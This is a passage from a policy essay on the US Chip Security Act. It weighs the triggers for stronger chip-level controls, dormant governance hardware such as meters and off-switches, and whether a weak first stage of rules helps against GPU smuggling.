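The Act was therefore close to passing in early December but was not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. The wording could still change, and the choice between "may" and "shall" in the second stage matters more than most of the details lobbyists have fought over.

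Foster has said he plans another bill that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. Inspectors could enforce these on any chip if they were ordinary legal permits. If the chip itself had to check for a license, Nvidia could start with firmware like Petrie's and move to built-in off-switch blocks in a later generation. Foster would need a new law to require that check, because the June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's functioning. A license to operate could also apply to chips inside the United States, which the Act does not cover.

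### What should trigger the next stage

The June amendment requires further study to start on a set date and leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary. A set date is simple and gives chip designers notice, but it doesn't depend on whether the first stage is working. The Secretary can respond to the evidence, but also to lobbying.

Congress could instead base the trigger on how much it costs to cheat. The June text already requires Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, but nothing follows from the answer. Suppose a smuggler earns an extra $10,000 per GPU, and faking the location check costs $1 million to develop plus $500 per GPU. Cheating pays if

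N × ($10,000 − $500) > $1,000,000

which is true for N of 106 or more, or 14 servers with eight GPUs each. A check like that would stop only small smugglers. The law could say that if faking the locations of 1,000 GPUs costs less than smugglers would earn from them, Commerce must require stronger protection in chips designed from then on. The estimate would be uncertain, so Commerce would need an outside team to attack the system each year and report what it spent.

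Commerce shouldn't order chipmakers to build a block that nobody has tested, however badly the first stage is doing. But starting research on the block only after the trigger would cause a very damaging delay. If the design takes three years and work starts at the end of 2026, the new chips could supply 90 percent of computing power by mid-2032. Starting after the study due at the end of 2028 would push that date to mid-2034, and at the current growth rate, the stock of chips without the mechanism would grow more than sixfold in those two extra years. It therefore makes sense to pay for prototypes during the first stage and let the trigger decide only whether chipmakers have to use them.

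### Whether to build in dormant hardware

Chipmakers could shorten the wait by including circuits that stay off until a later rule requires them. The H100 is a precedent, because its circuits for confidential computing were already in customers' GPUs when Nvidia released the software to use them.

If all chipmakers included a dormant governance block and governments decided two years later to use it, a firmware update could activate it on chips with about 84 percent of the world's computing power, assuming the current growth rate. Without the dormant block, no chips would be ready, and governments would have to wait for a new design. Under the assumptions used for the off-switch, including the blocks would cost $50 to $230 per chip, and most of that money would be wasted if no government ever used them. A single small block like Caliptra would cost far less.

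Dormant circuits have drawbacks besides the cost of extra silicon. They would first be used at scale after millions of chips already had them, so any flaw would be permanent and widespread. Attackers would have years to study the circuits before anyone relied on them. Buyers might also doubt that the circuits were really off. According to Nvidia, similar doubts about the H20 discouraged Chinese customers, and a chip with a dormant off-switch really would contain the mechanism buyers suspected.

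A dormant meter seems a better choice than a dormant off-switch. It could count operations and sign the total but couldn't stop the chip, so a mistake would do less harm and customers would have less to fear. Chipmakers could publish the meter's design and turn it on early in a few willing data centers, to find faults before millions of chips depended on it. Activation could require signatures from several parties, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for updates. An off-switch is worth the greater risk only for governments that already expect to need one.

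### Whether a weak first stage helps

A weak rule can make a stronger one easier. Only a year after offering Fleet Intelligence as an option, Nvidia announced that some customers would have to use it. The US also tightened its export limits after the A800 showed that the first rule was weak.

The Chip Security Act's history is less encouraging. Lawmakers dropped workload verification from its second stage within about two months of the bill's introduction and later made that stage optional, all before the first stage had taken effect. Companies that comply with a simple rule can also argue that the problem is solved. If inventory monitoring counts toward the requirement, Nvidia might satisfy much of it with Fleet Intelligence in its current form, even though CSET found that inventory tools fell short on security.

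The two cases seem to differ in whether anyone could see the first stage failing. Nvidia advertised the A800, so regulators knew exactly how it had avoided the rule. An audit announced in advance may find nothing even if smuggling continues, and a clean record would then weaken the case for doing more. Pings produce a record of chips that stopped responding, which investigators can follow up. The June amendment allows Commerce to require reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. Making those reports mandatory and publishing the totals would do more to keep a second stage from being dropped than setting another deadline for a study.
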